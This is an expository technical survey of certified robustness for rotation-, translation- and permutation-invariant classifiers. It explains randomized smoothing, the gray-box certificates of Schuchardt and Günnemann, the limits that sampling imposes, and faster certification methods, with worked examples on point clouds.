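# Certified Robustness of Symmetric Classifiers: Gray-Box, White-Box and Randomized-Smoothing Guarantees

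## Symmetric classifiers, certificates and the meaning of gray-box

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a laser scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. A symmetric classifier gives the same answer when someone rotates, shifts or reorders its input, so it labels a scan of a chair "chair" whichever way the chair faces. Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving that changes to an input, within a stated limit, cannot change a classifier's answer. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, were the first to combine the two subjects. They showed that knowing a model is symmetric makes it possible to prove more about its robustness, though how much more varies a good deal with the symmetry. They called these guarantees "gray-box", a term that has a different meaning in security research.

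### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it. With images, the modification is often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early cases against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective general method, which is to define an objective that measures how close the model is to the wrong answer and then follow its gradient. Attackers alter three-dimensional data by moving, inserting or deleting points, and some of their attacks work physically, through the laser scanners (LiDAR) that self-driving cars use.

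The obvious way to test a defence is to attack it, but Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences by designing an attack for each. A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, because its designers have checked only a finite number of modified inputs out of an infinite set.

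A certificate covers the whole set. It is a proof that the prediction $y^* = f(X)$ for an input $X$ stays the same for every input in a specified set $\mathbb{B}$, the certified region:

$$f(X') = y^* \quad \text{for all } X' \in \mathbb{B}.$$

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, produced an early certificate for neural networks with a single hidden layer. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise its test error above 35%. That figure is an upper bound on the worst-case error. The error caused by an actual attack is a lower bound, and the true worst case lies between the two. Certificates are often conservative, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so the gap can be wide.

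Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that the certifier bounds everything the network could compute on the region. Others are probabilistic, and their probability of failure is at most a value the certifier chooses in advance. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classifies randomized smoothing, the method behind most of the certificates discussed below, as probabilistic.

A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns one fixed class for every input, with a constant probability of 0.75. It receives a certificate for every input but is useless. If an attacker has already modified an input, the wrong class can be certified. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts a test input only if the prediction is both correct and provably robust.

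### Point clouds and the size of a change

The symmetries in question are easiest to see on a point cloud, a list of points in space such as a laser scanner records. With $N$ points in $D$ dimensions, the cloud is an $N \times D$ matrix $X$ with one point per row. Take the corners of a rectangle in the plane:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker who modifies the cloud replaces $X$ by $X' = X + \Delta$, where the perturbation $\Delta$ is a matrix of the same shape. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

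$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \Delta_{n,d}^2}.$$

Moving one corner by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5, and moving all four corners by 0.5 gives one of size 1.

This measure assigns large sizes to some harmless changes. Shifting the whole rectangle three units to the right makes every row of $\Delta$ equal to $(3, 0)$, for a size of 6. Rotating the rectangle a quarter-turn about the origin gives a size of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. Swapping the first and third rows, which only reorders the list of corners, gives $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. But moving the third corner from $(2,1)$ to $(2,2)$, so that the shape is no longer a rectangle, gives a size of only 1. A certificate that covers every perturbation smaller than 2 would therefore cover this last change but none of the three harmless ones.

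### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

The harmless changes form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which applying one after another gives a transformation in the set, every transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it, and one transformation, the identity, does nothing. Rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group, since a turn of 30° followed by a turn of 40° is a turn of 70°, and a turn of −70° undoes it.

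A translation in the group $T(D)$ adds the same vector $t$ to every row of the matrix $X$, giving $X + \mathbf{1}_N t^T$, where $\mathbf{1}_N$ is a column of ones. A rotation in $SO(D)$ multiplies every row by a rotation matrix $R$, giving $XR^T$. A permutation in $S(N)$ reorders the rows, giving $PX$, where $P$ is a matrix of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. Rotations and translations together make up $SE(D)$, and adding reflections gives the Euclidean group $E(D)$, which contains every transformation of space that preserves distances.

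The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into. If $t \circ X$ stands for the result of applying the transformation $t$ to $X$, then

$$[X]_{\mathbb{T}} = \{\, t \circ X \mid t \in \mathbb{T} \,\}.$$

For a given group, every input belongs to exactly one orbit. The orbit of the four-point rectangle under permutation has 24 members, one for each ordering of its rows. Under translation, the orbit is infinite, with a copy of the rectangle at every position in the plane. Under rotation about the origin, it is a closed loop of matrices with the same norm as $X$. The half-turn gives the matrix farthest from $X$, at a distance of about 6.3.

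A classifier $f$ is invariant under a group if $f(t \circ X) = f(X)$ for every input $X$ and every transformation $t$ in the group, so its output is constant on each orbit.

Equivariance is more general than invariance. The group also acts on the output, and transforming the input transforms the output to match, so $f(t \circ X) = t \circ f(X)$. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule. If the molecule is rotated, the force vectors should rotate with it. A group may act differently on inputs and outputs. In a model that labels each point of a scanned aeroplane as wing or fuselage, reordering the points should reorder the labels, but rotating the aeroplane should leave them unchanged. Invariance is the case in which the group does nothing to the output,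 which is natural when the output is a single class label. A model does not necessarily have the same symmetries as its task.

### How to build an invariant model

Training a model on rotated copies of its data makes it more likely to classify them the same way, but a proof requires that rotation never change the output for any input, including those outside the training data. Designers therefore build this invariance into the model.

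Translation is the easy case because the model first subtracts the mean of the points from every row. For the rectangle, the mean is $(1, 0.5)$. If the cloud is shifted three units to the right, the mean becomes $(4, 0.5)$, so subtracting it cancels the shift and the rest of the model receives the same numbers as before.

Pooling is a common way to make a classifier invariant to permutation. PointNet, a widely used point-cloud network, computes features for each point with one shared set of weights and then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points. This maximum is the same whatever order the points are listed in.

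One way to make a classifier rotation-invariant is to turn every point cloud into a canonical pose before classifying it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points spread out most, and the model lines these up with the coordinate axes. These directions have no preferred sign, so a three-dimensional cloud has $2^3 = 8$ candidate poses. If some of the spreads are nearly equal, their order is ambiguous too, and there can be up to 48 poses. Schuchardt and Günnemann ran the network on all 8 or 48 poses and averaged the class scores. In one of their models, they replaced the plain average with a self-attention layer that learns how to weight the poses.

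Averaging also works without canonical poses. Given any function $h$ and a finite group, the average of $h(t \circ X)$ over all transformations $t$ is invariant, because transforming $X$ first only shuffles the terms of the sum. For a continuous group such as the rotations, an integral replaces the sum. Four points have only 24 orderings, but the clouds in Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments had 1,024 points and therefore $1{,}024!$ orderings, too many for any computer to average over. Pooling is the practical choice there.

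### Two meanings of gray-box

Security researchers use "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" to describe how much an attacker knows about a system. These definitions follow the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. This is a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read the answers, yet recent methods often evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the whole model but not its training data.

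Schuchardt and Günnemann use the terms white-box, black-box and gray-box to describe what the person writing the proof knows about the model. A white-box certificate comes from analysing the model's internals, such as its weights and nonlinearities. A black-box certificate uses only the model's probability of predicting each class when random noise is added to the input, and it holds for every model with the same probabilities. A gray-box certificate uses these probabilities plus some structural fact about the model, in their case its invariance.

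| | What the attacker knows | What the certifier's proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Little or nothing beyond the answers to queries | Prediction probabilities under random noise |
| Gray-box | Part of the system, such as the architecture without the parameters | Those probabilities and a structural fact, such as invariance |
| White-box | The whole system, including parameters and training data | The model's weights and operations |

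Any entry in one column can go with any entry in the other. The columns are easy to confuse because *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines the certifier's "black-box" information as whatever limited query access provides, which is nearly the definition of a black-box attacker. A certifier who writes a black-box proof usually has the model's weights, but the proof doesn't use them and therefore applies to any other architecture.

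A certificate can also be gray-box because it uses a structural fact other than invariance. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by passing messages between neighbours. The proof uses only this message passing and no other detail of the architecture. A white-box certificate may apply to only one design, so researchers would have to derive a new one for each new design. The analysis assumes a powerful attacker who can take over entire nodes and change their features arbitrarily.

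Schuchardt and Günnemann certify a smoothed classifier $f$, which returns the class that a base classifier $g$ predicts most often when noise is added to the input. Their gray-box certificate uses the symmetry of $g$ and the clean prediction probability $p$, which is the probability that $g$ returns the predicted class on noisy copies of the unperturbed input. The certificate guarantees that no input in the certified region changes the prediction, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model, including its weights.

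The certifier's knowledge affects only the size of the region the proof can cover. A black-box certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same $p$, including the most fragile one. Knowing that $g$ is invariant rules out some of those classifiers, so the most fragile one left may be more robust than before, but never less.

An attacker who knows everything about a model may still have limited control over it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify attackers by capability as well as by knowledge. A certificate of this kind covers only changes to inputs at test time that stay within the certified region. It does not protect against someone who corrupts the training data or rewrites the model's parameters. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates may use them to guide the search for adversarial examples beyond the certified region.

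The two pieces of knowledge behind a gray-box certificate, $p$ and the symmetry, are not equally secure. The certifier estimates $p$ by sampling, and in Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments each certificate held with 99.9% probability. The other 0.1% allows for an unlucky draw of noise, and an attacker who studies the weights cannot increase it as long as the draw is unpredictable. The proof treats the symmetry as exact, with no allowance for error, so the theorem does not apply to a model that is only roughly invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore switched from 8 canonical poses to 48 whenever two of the spreads agreed to within about one part in 100,000.

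## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee from the clean prediction probability

Randomized smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier $f$, which returns the class that the base classifier $g$ predicts most often on noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a provable defence and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their guarantee was loose. Li and colleagues later proved a stronger one, but it was still loose. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the best guarantee possible from the clean prediction probability $p$ alone. The gray-box certificates of Schuchardt and Günnemann start from this result.

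### Voting over noisy copies

Let $\varepsilon$ be a matrix of the same shape as $X$ whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$f(X) = \arg\max_{y} \Pr[g(X + \varepsilon) = y].$$

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical norm of about 194. With that noise, Cohen and colleagues certify photographs against perturbations of norm 1 or 2. They suggest that the large random change drowns out the small adversarial one.

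A network trained only on clean images may well misclassify these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues train $g$ on images with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$. Their theorem holds for any $g$, but a $g$ that classifies noisy images poorly has a low $p$, which gives a small certificate or none.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it:

1. Run $g$ on a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and note the most common class.
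2. Run $g$ on a much larger number of fresh copies (100,000) and count how often that class comes up.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound for $p$, which exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. They set $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, issue a certificate based on it. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then overestimate its probability.

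A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius. Such a perturbation can push the winning class down to just over half the votes, and the procedure will then often abstain. The certificate doesn't prevent this because it only guarantees that the answer from $f$ stays the same.

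### The worst-case classifier is a half-space

Suppose an attacker replaces $X$ by $X' = X + \Delta$. The smoothed classifier still returns $y^*$ if $g$ returns $y^*$ on more than half of the noisy copies of $X'$. The certifier knows only $p$, and therefore looks for the base classifier with that $p$ that does worst at $X'$:

$$\min_{h} \; \Pr[h(X' + \varepsilon) = y^*] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[h(X + \varepsilon) = y^*] \ge p.$$

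Choosing $h$ comes down to choosing the region of input space in which $h$ returns $y^*$. This region must contain at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $X$ and as few as possible of the noisy copies of $X'$. For a point $Z$, the relevant quantity is how much likelier it is as a noisy copy of $X'$ than as a noisy copy of $X$. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

$$\frac{\mu_{X'}(Z)}{\mu_{X}(Z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \Delta, Z - X\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

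where $\langle \Delta, Z - X\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Points with a low ratio are cheap, since they add a lot of probability at $X$ and little at $X'$. The worst-case region $S$ therefore takes in points in order of increasing ratio, up to some threshold $t$, until it holds exactly a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $X$.

No region $A$ that holds at least a share $p$ at $X$ has a lower probability at $X'$ than $S$. Replacing $S$ with $A$ removes some points of $S$ and adds others from outside it, and the added points must carry at least as much probability at $X$ as the removed ones. Every added point has a ratio above $t$ and every removed point has a ratio of at most $t$, so the exchange cannot lower the probability at $X'$. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical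 test between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that a noisy point came from $X$ and that it came from $X'$.

The ratio depends on $Z$ only through $\langle \Delta, Z - X\rangle$, which measures how far $Z$ lies from $X$ in the direction of the attack. So $S$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to $\Delta$:

$$S = \{\, Z : \langle \Delta, Z - X\rangle \le \sigma \|\Delta\|_2\, \Phi^{-1}(p) \,\}.$$

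$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most $z$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, maps a probability to the corresponding $z$.

### The bound and the radius

Only one direction now matters. Write $u = \langle \Delta, Z - X\rangle / (\sigma\|\Delta\|_2)$ for the position of $Z$ along the attack, in units of $\sigma$. For noisy copies of $X$, $u$ is a standard normal random number, and $Z$ lies in $S$ when $u \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$, which happens with probability $p$ as required. For noisy copies of $X'$, the whole distribution of $u$ moves by $\|\Delta\|_2/\sigma$ towards the boundary. The probability of $y^*$ at the perturbed input is therefore at least

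$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, so $f(X') = y^*$ for every perturbation with

$$\|\Delta\|_2 < r, \qquad r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 0.84, so the radius $r$ is about 0.42. After a perturbation of size 0.3, the probability of $y^*$ is still at least $\Phi(0.84 - 0.6)$, or about 0.60. For the four-corner rectangle, the certificate covers moving one corner by 0.4 or all four by 0.2, since both perturbations have size 0.4. It does not cover moving all four by 0.4, which has size 0.8.

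In practice, the certifier replaces $p$ in the formula with its lower confidence bound. If $g$ returns $y^*$ on 8,000 of 10,000 noisy copies, the bound at $\alpha = 0.001$ is about 0.787 and the radius drops from 0.42 to 0.40.

So far the proof has treated all the other classes as a single opponent. If the certifier also knows that no other class has a probability above $p_B$, the worst case has two half-spaces facing each other, one for $y^*$ and one for the runner-up. The attack lowers the probability of $y^*$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\Delta\|_2/\sigma)$ and raises that of the runner-up to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\Delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The two are equal at

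$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Setting $p_B = 1 - p$ gives the earlier formula. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, lowering $p_B$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.53. This form can also certify a class that wins with less than half the vote. With the same $\sigma$, $p = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.2$ give a radius of about 0.18. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless set $p_B = 1 - p$ in their experiments, which avoids estimating the other classes' probabilities, and most later work does the same.

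### Why sampling caps the radius

As $p$ approaches 1, the radius grows without limit, but a certifier with a finite number of samples can never show that $p$ is that close to 1. Suppose $g$ returns the same class for every possible input, so that no perturbation whatever can change $f$. All $n$ noisy copies will agree. If the true probability were $p$, the chance of $n$ agreeing votes would be $p^n$, and this falls below $\alpha$ only when $p$ is below $\alpha^{1/n}$. The certifier can therefore claim $p \ge \alpha^{1/n}$ and no more, and the largest radius available is

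$$r_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound on $p$ is 0.99931 and the cap is about $3.2\sigma$. More samples raise it very slowly:

| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.8\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.3\sigma$ |

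This is why the graphs of certified accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' paper decline gradually with the radius and then drop suddenly to zero.

The cap is a multiple of $\sigma$, so adding more noise can allow larger changes to be certified, but it also destroys detail that $g$ uses. On ImageNet, $\sigma = 0.25$ gave an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were correctly classified and certified at radius 3. These are small changes by human standards, since a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Larger images can be classified under more noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that a smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images with twice the resolution, with twice the certified radius, by first averaging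 each block of four pixels, which halves the noise.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their certificate tight because $p$ alone cannot certify a larger region. For any perturbation $\Delta$ bigger than $r$, the half-space classifier has the same $p$ at $X$, but its prediction changes at $X + \Delta$. The perturbations that $p$ alone can certify therefore form a ball of radius $r$. If $g$ is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and $r$ equals the distance from $X$ to the decision boundary.

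The certificate's tightness does not determine how robust a particular nonlinear classifier is. Suppose that $g$ returns $y^*$ whenever its input lies within some fixed distance of $X$ and another class everywhere else, and that this distance gives $p = 0.8$. For a cloud of 1,024 points in three dimensions, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same until the perturbation reaches about $8\sigma$, roughly ten times the certified radius of $0.84\sigma$. The cloud has 3,072 coordinates, and in that many dimensions a random noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any given attack, so the attack lengthens the total displacement only slightly. The certified radius is smaller because it must also hold for the half-space classifier, whose wrong answers all lie in the direction where the attack is most effective.

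*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studies this gap for noise spread uniformly over a ball, when the wrong class fills a cone with its tip at the input. The narrower the cone, the more the certificate underestimates the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class, and for narrow cones the gap grows with the dimension. In the limit, the certificate guarantees a probability of 0 where the true value is 1. That extreme depends on uniform noise, which gives no information about the classifier outside the ball. With Gaussian noise, $p = 1$ would give an infinite radius.

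Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for the gap in trained models. For uniform noise, if the certificate is optimal at an input, the probability of the predicted class must fall as the noise ball grows. They enlarged the ball by 0.05 for three classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the probability rose at nearly half of the correctly classified images. The classifier is more robust at those images than its certificate guarantees, although the test doesn't measure by how much.

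### Adding the gradient

To get a larger certificate, we need to rule out the half-space by adding another fact about $g$ as a constraint in the minimisation over $h$.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) independently added the gradient of the smoothed probability, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest change at $X$. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, the half-space has the steepest gradient. If the measured gradient is smaller, the half-space is ruled out, and the new worst case is a classifier that returns $y^*$ only within a slab between two parallel boundaries.

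The slab limits how much knowing the gradient can help. Even when the gradient is zero, the wrong answers can be split between two opposite directions, so the guarantee is roughly the one for a classifier with half as many errors. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.63, and any other gradient raises it less. The relative gain shrinks as $p$ grows. Levine and colleagues proved that their bound is tight, so they describe the small gain as a fundamental negative result. In the example where $g$ returns $y^*$ inside a ball around $X$, the gradient at $X$ is exactly zero, but the certified radius is only about $1.3\sigma$, while the true radius is $8\sigma$.

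Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. The base classifier returns only a label, so the certifier has to infer the gradient from the labels returned under different noise vectors. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that the full gradient vector takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. The certificate for a Frobenius-norm ball needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate. But even on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gain with fewer than 10 million samples.

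They then proposed a variant that needs less computation. For each noise vector $\varepsilon$, the certifier runs $g$ on both $X + \varepsilon$ and $X - \varepsilon$. If $g$ is wrong on both, the two errors lie on opposite sides of $X$, so the same attack cannot exploit both. The number of samples required does not depend on the dimension. The variant gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly at a million samples and for images whose certified radius was initially small. For images with an already large radius, the extra estimation error could reduce it, typically by less than 1%.

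Mohapatra and colleagues used the gradient to change the certified region from a ball to a shape that extends furthest in the direction in which the probability of $y^*$ rises and least far in the opposite direction. The ordinary radius is the shortest distance to the edge of this region, and it improved only marginally in their experiments. But they found significant gains against attackers who may alter only the red channel of an image, and against attackers with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, although smoothing with uniform noise still does better against the second kind. They also proved that all the higher derivatives together would determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier completely, though no one has a practical way to estimate them.

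### Adding a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* keeps the smoothed classifier as it is and also measures how often $g$ is right under a second noise distribution. In the ImageNet experiments, this is the first distribution with all noise vectors above a certain length removed. In high dimensions, a half-space that contains 80% of the original noisy copies also contains only about 80% of those with shorter noise vectors, so if $g$ is right on all of the latter, the region where it is right cannot be that half-space.

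If $g$ makes no errors for a fixed share of the shortest noise vectors, the radius is at least $0.02\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for a sufficiently large input dimension $d$. The usual certificate grows with the dimension only if $p$ does, and in practice $p$ stays about the same from one dataset to another. The theorem requires generalized Gaussian noise whose length varies more than that of ordinary Gaussian noise. It also assumes the probabilities are known exactly, and sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with $\sqrt{d}$.

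With two constraints, the simple Neyman–Pearson argument no longer applies, so the certifier uses binary search to solve an optimisation problem with two multipliers. The experiments split 100,000 samples evenly between the two distributions to make the comparison with the usual certificate fair. At radius 2, certified accuracy for models trained with plain noise rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, it rose only from 47.0% to 48.4%.

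Both sides of that comparison use the generalized Gaussian noise. The paper acknowledges that ordinary Gaussian smoothing, with the best training methods and Cohen and colleagues' formula, reaches similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. So the second distribution makes the proof stronger for a given model, but by 2022 it had not produced a more robust model. Existing training methods are all designed to raise $p$, and the paper suggests that training tailored to the new certificate might do better.

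Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a certifier can approximate the true robustness of $f$ as closely as desired by using enough different noise distributions. In their proof, the number of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Adding a fact about the architecture

Gradients and second distributions are further measurements of $g$ that the certifier must estimate from samples. Invariance is a structural fact that needs no samples, and it enters the minimisation as the constraint that $h$ must be constant on every orbit.

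Another is message passing, which Scholten and colleagues use to certify predictions against attackers who take over whole nodes of a graph. The Gaussian formula cannot cover such an attack, because the change can be larger than any radius $r$. The smoothing in their certificate randomly deletes edges and masks node features, so a message from a captured node often fails to reach the node that $g$ is classifying. When no such message arrives, the prediction is the same as without the attack. The probability of $y^*$ can therefore fall by at most the probability that some message from a captured node gets through. If $p$ is 0.8 and that probability is 0.2, then $y^*$ keeps a probability of at least 0.6, however large the change.

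### What a certificate costs

With 100,000 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a single 2018 graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Some earlier methods reduce the average time by stopping once the estimate is stable or by drawing fewer samples for easy inputs, but they still run $g$ many times on every input.

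*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than the image. The paper reports that the method reduces computation per input almost tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while keeping formal guarantees, and that the base classifier no longer needs training on noisy images.

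The other two reduce certification to a single run of a network, but both weaken the guarantee to do it. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict, from the clean input alone, the class probabilities that sampling would find. It compares these predictions with real sampling on a held-out set of inputs and computes a safety margin $\delta$ from the errors. If the network predicts a top probability $q$, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta)$. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from sampling with up to 10,000 copies per input. Preparing the second network also takes a lot of sampling, so the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 inputs.

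In Cohen and colleagues' certificate, the 0.1% chance of failure comes from the random noise and applies to each input separately, however unusual. Park and colleagues bound a probability that is averaged over inputs as well as over the noise. Their margin $\delta$ is large enough for most inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out set, but it may consistently be too small for a particular kind of input. The theorem does not cover inputs that an attacker has already modified, because they do not come from that distribution.

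*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this last problem with a test that takes little compute. The test is tuned on held-out inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass it even though an attack has changed their prediction. Only the unmodified inputs have to resemble the held-out ones. On ImageNet, with that share set at 5% and a small radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images, while full sampling certified 70%. The test needed one run of the network per image, plus 50 to choose the label, while full sampling needed 2,000.

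If the system falls back on full sampling whenever the quicker test rejects an image, the share of approved images rises to 72%, with an average of 829 runs. This share is larger than full sampling certifies alone, so some approved images have no individual proof. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only on average, not for any particular input, class or group. All the failures could fall in one class that makes up 5% of the data, and the average would still be within the limit.

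## Extending a certified region along orbits

The orbit-based certificate of Schuchardt and Günnemann starts from a region that another method has certified and adds every transformed copy of the inputs in it. This takes very little extra computation, because the certifier does not have to run the network again.

### The proof

Let $f$ be invariant under a group $\mathbb{T}$, and let $\mathbb{B}$ be a region on which some certificate guarantees the prediction $y^*$. Suppose an attacker produces an input $X'$ outside $\mathbb{B}$, but a transformation $t$ from the group moves it to a point $Z = t \circ X'$ inside $\mathbb{B}$. Then

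$$f(X') = f(t \circ X') = f(Z) = y^*.$$

The first equality holds because $f$ is invariant, and the last holds because the certificate covers $Z$. The prediction is therefore the same throughout the larger region

$$\tilde{\mathbb{B}} = \bigcup_{Z \in \mathbb{B}} [Z]_{\mathbb{T}},$$

which is the union of the orbits of all members of $\mathbb{B}$.

A cloud of two points on a line is the easiest case to picture. Two numbers describe it, so each cloud is a position in a plane, and smoothing certifies a disc of radius $r$ around $X$. Shifting both points by the same amount moves the cloud diagonally across this plane. If $f$ is translation-invariant, the certified region therefore extends from the disc to an infinitely long diagonal strip of width $2r$. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the strip, although the prediction may well be the same there.

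The proof doesn't depend on how the certifier obtained $\mathbb{B}$, so it also works for a region from a white-box analysis. But in 2022 no white-box certificate existed for rotation-invariant models, and Schuchardt and Günnemann used randomized smoothing.

### Why Gaussian smoothing keeps the symmetry

The proof requires the smoothed classifier $f$ to be invariant. Designers build the invariance into the base classifier $g$, and adding noise could destroy it. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every direction, preserves invariance under permutations and under all transformations in the Euclidean group $E(D)$.

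Take a transformation $t$ that multiplies every row of $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) and then adds a vector $b$. Let $W$ be the matrix of Gaussian noise. Since $AA^T$ is the identity matrix,

$$t \circ X + W = XA^T + \mathbf{1}_N b^T + W = (X + WA)A^T + \mathbf{1}_N b^T = t \circ (X + WA).$$

So adding the noise $W$ after the transformation is the same as adding the noise $WA$ before it. Each row of $WA$ is a row of $W$ that has been through a rotation or reflection, and for isotropic Gaussian noise this makes no difference to the distribution. Because $g$ is invariant, we can also drop $t$:

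$$\Pr[g(t \circ X + W) = y] = \Pr[g(X + WA) = y] = \Pr[g(X + W) = y].$$

Every class has the same probability at $t \circ X$ as at $X$, so $f$ makes the same prediction at both. For a permutation, $PX + W = P(X + P^TW)$, and $P^TW$ has the same distribution as $W$ because it only reorders the noise's independent and identically distributed rows. Schuchardt and colleagues later extended the result to every group that preserves Frobenius distances, including combinations of rotations, translations and permutations.

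Other noise can break the symmetry. Suppose the input is a point in the plane and smoothing adds an independent uniform random number between −1 and 1 to each coordinate. Let $g$ return "near" for points within 1.2 of the origin and "far" otherwise, so that $g$ is exactly rotation-invariant. At $(1, 0)$, the noisy copies fill an axis-aligned square. About 52% of them lie within 1.2 of the origin, so $f$ returns "near". Rotating the point by 45° moves it to about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The square moves with the point but does not turn, so only about 48% of the noisy copies lie within 1.2 of the origin, and $f$ returns "far".

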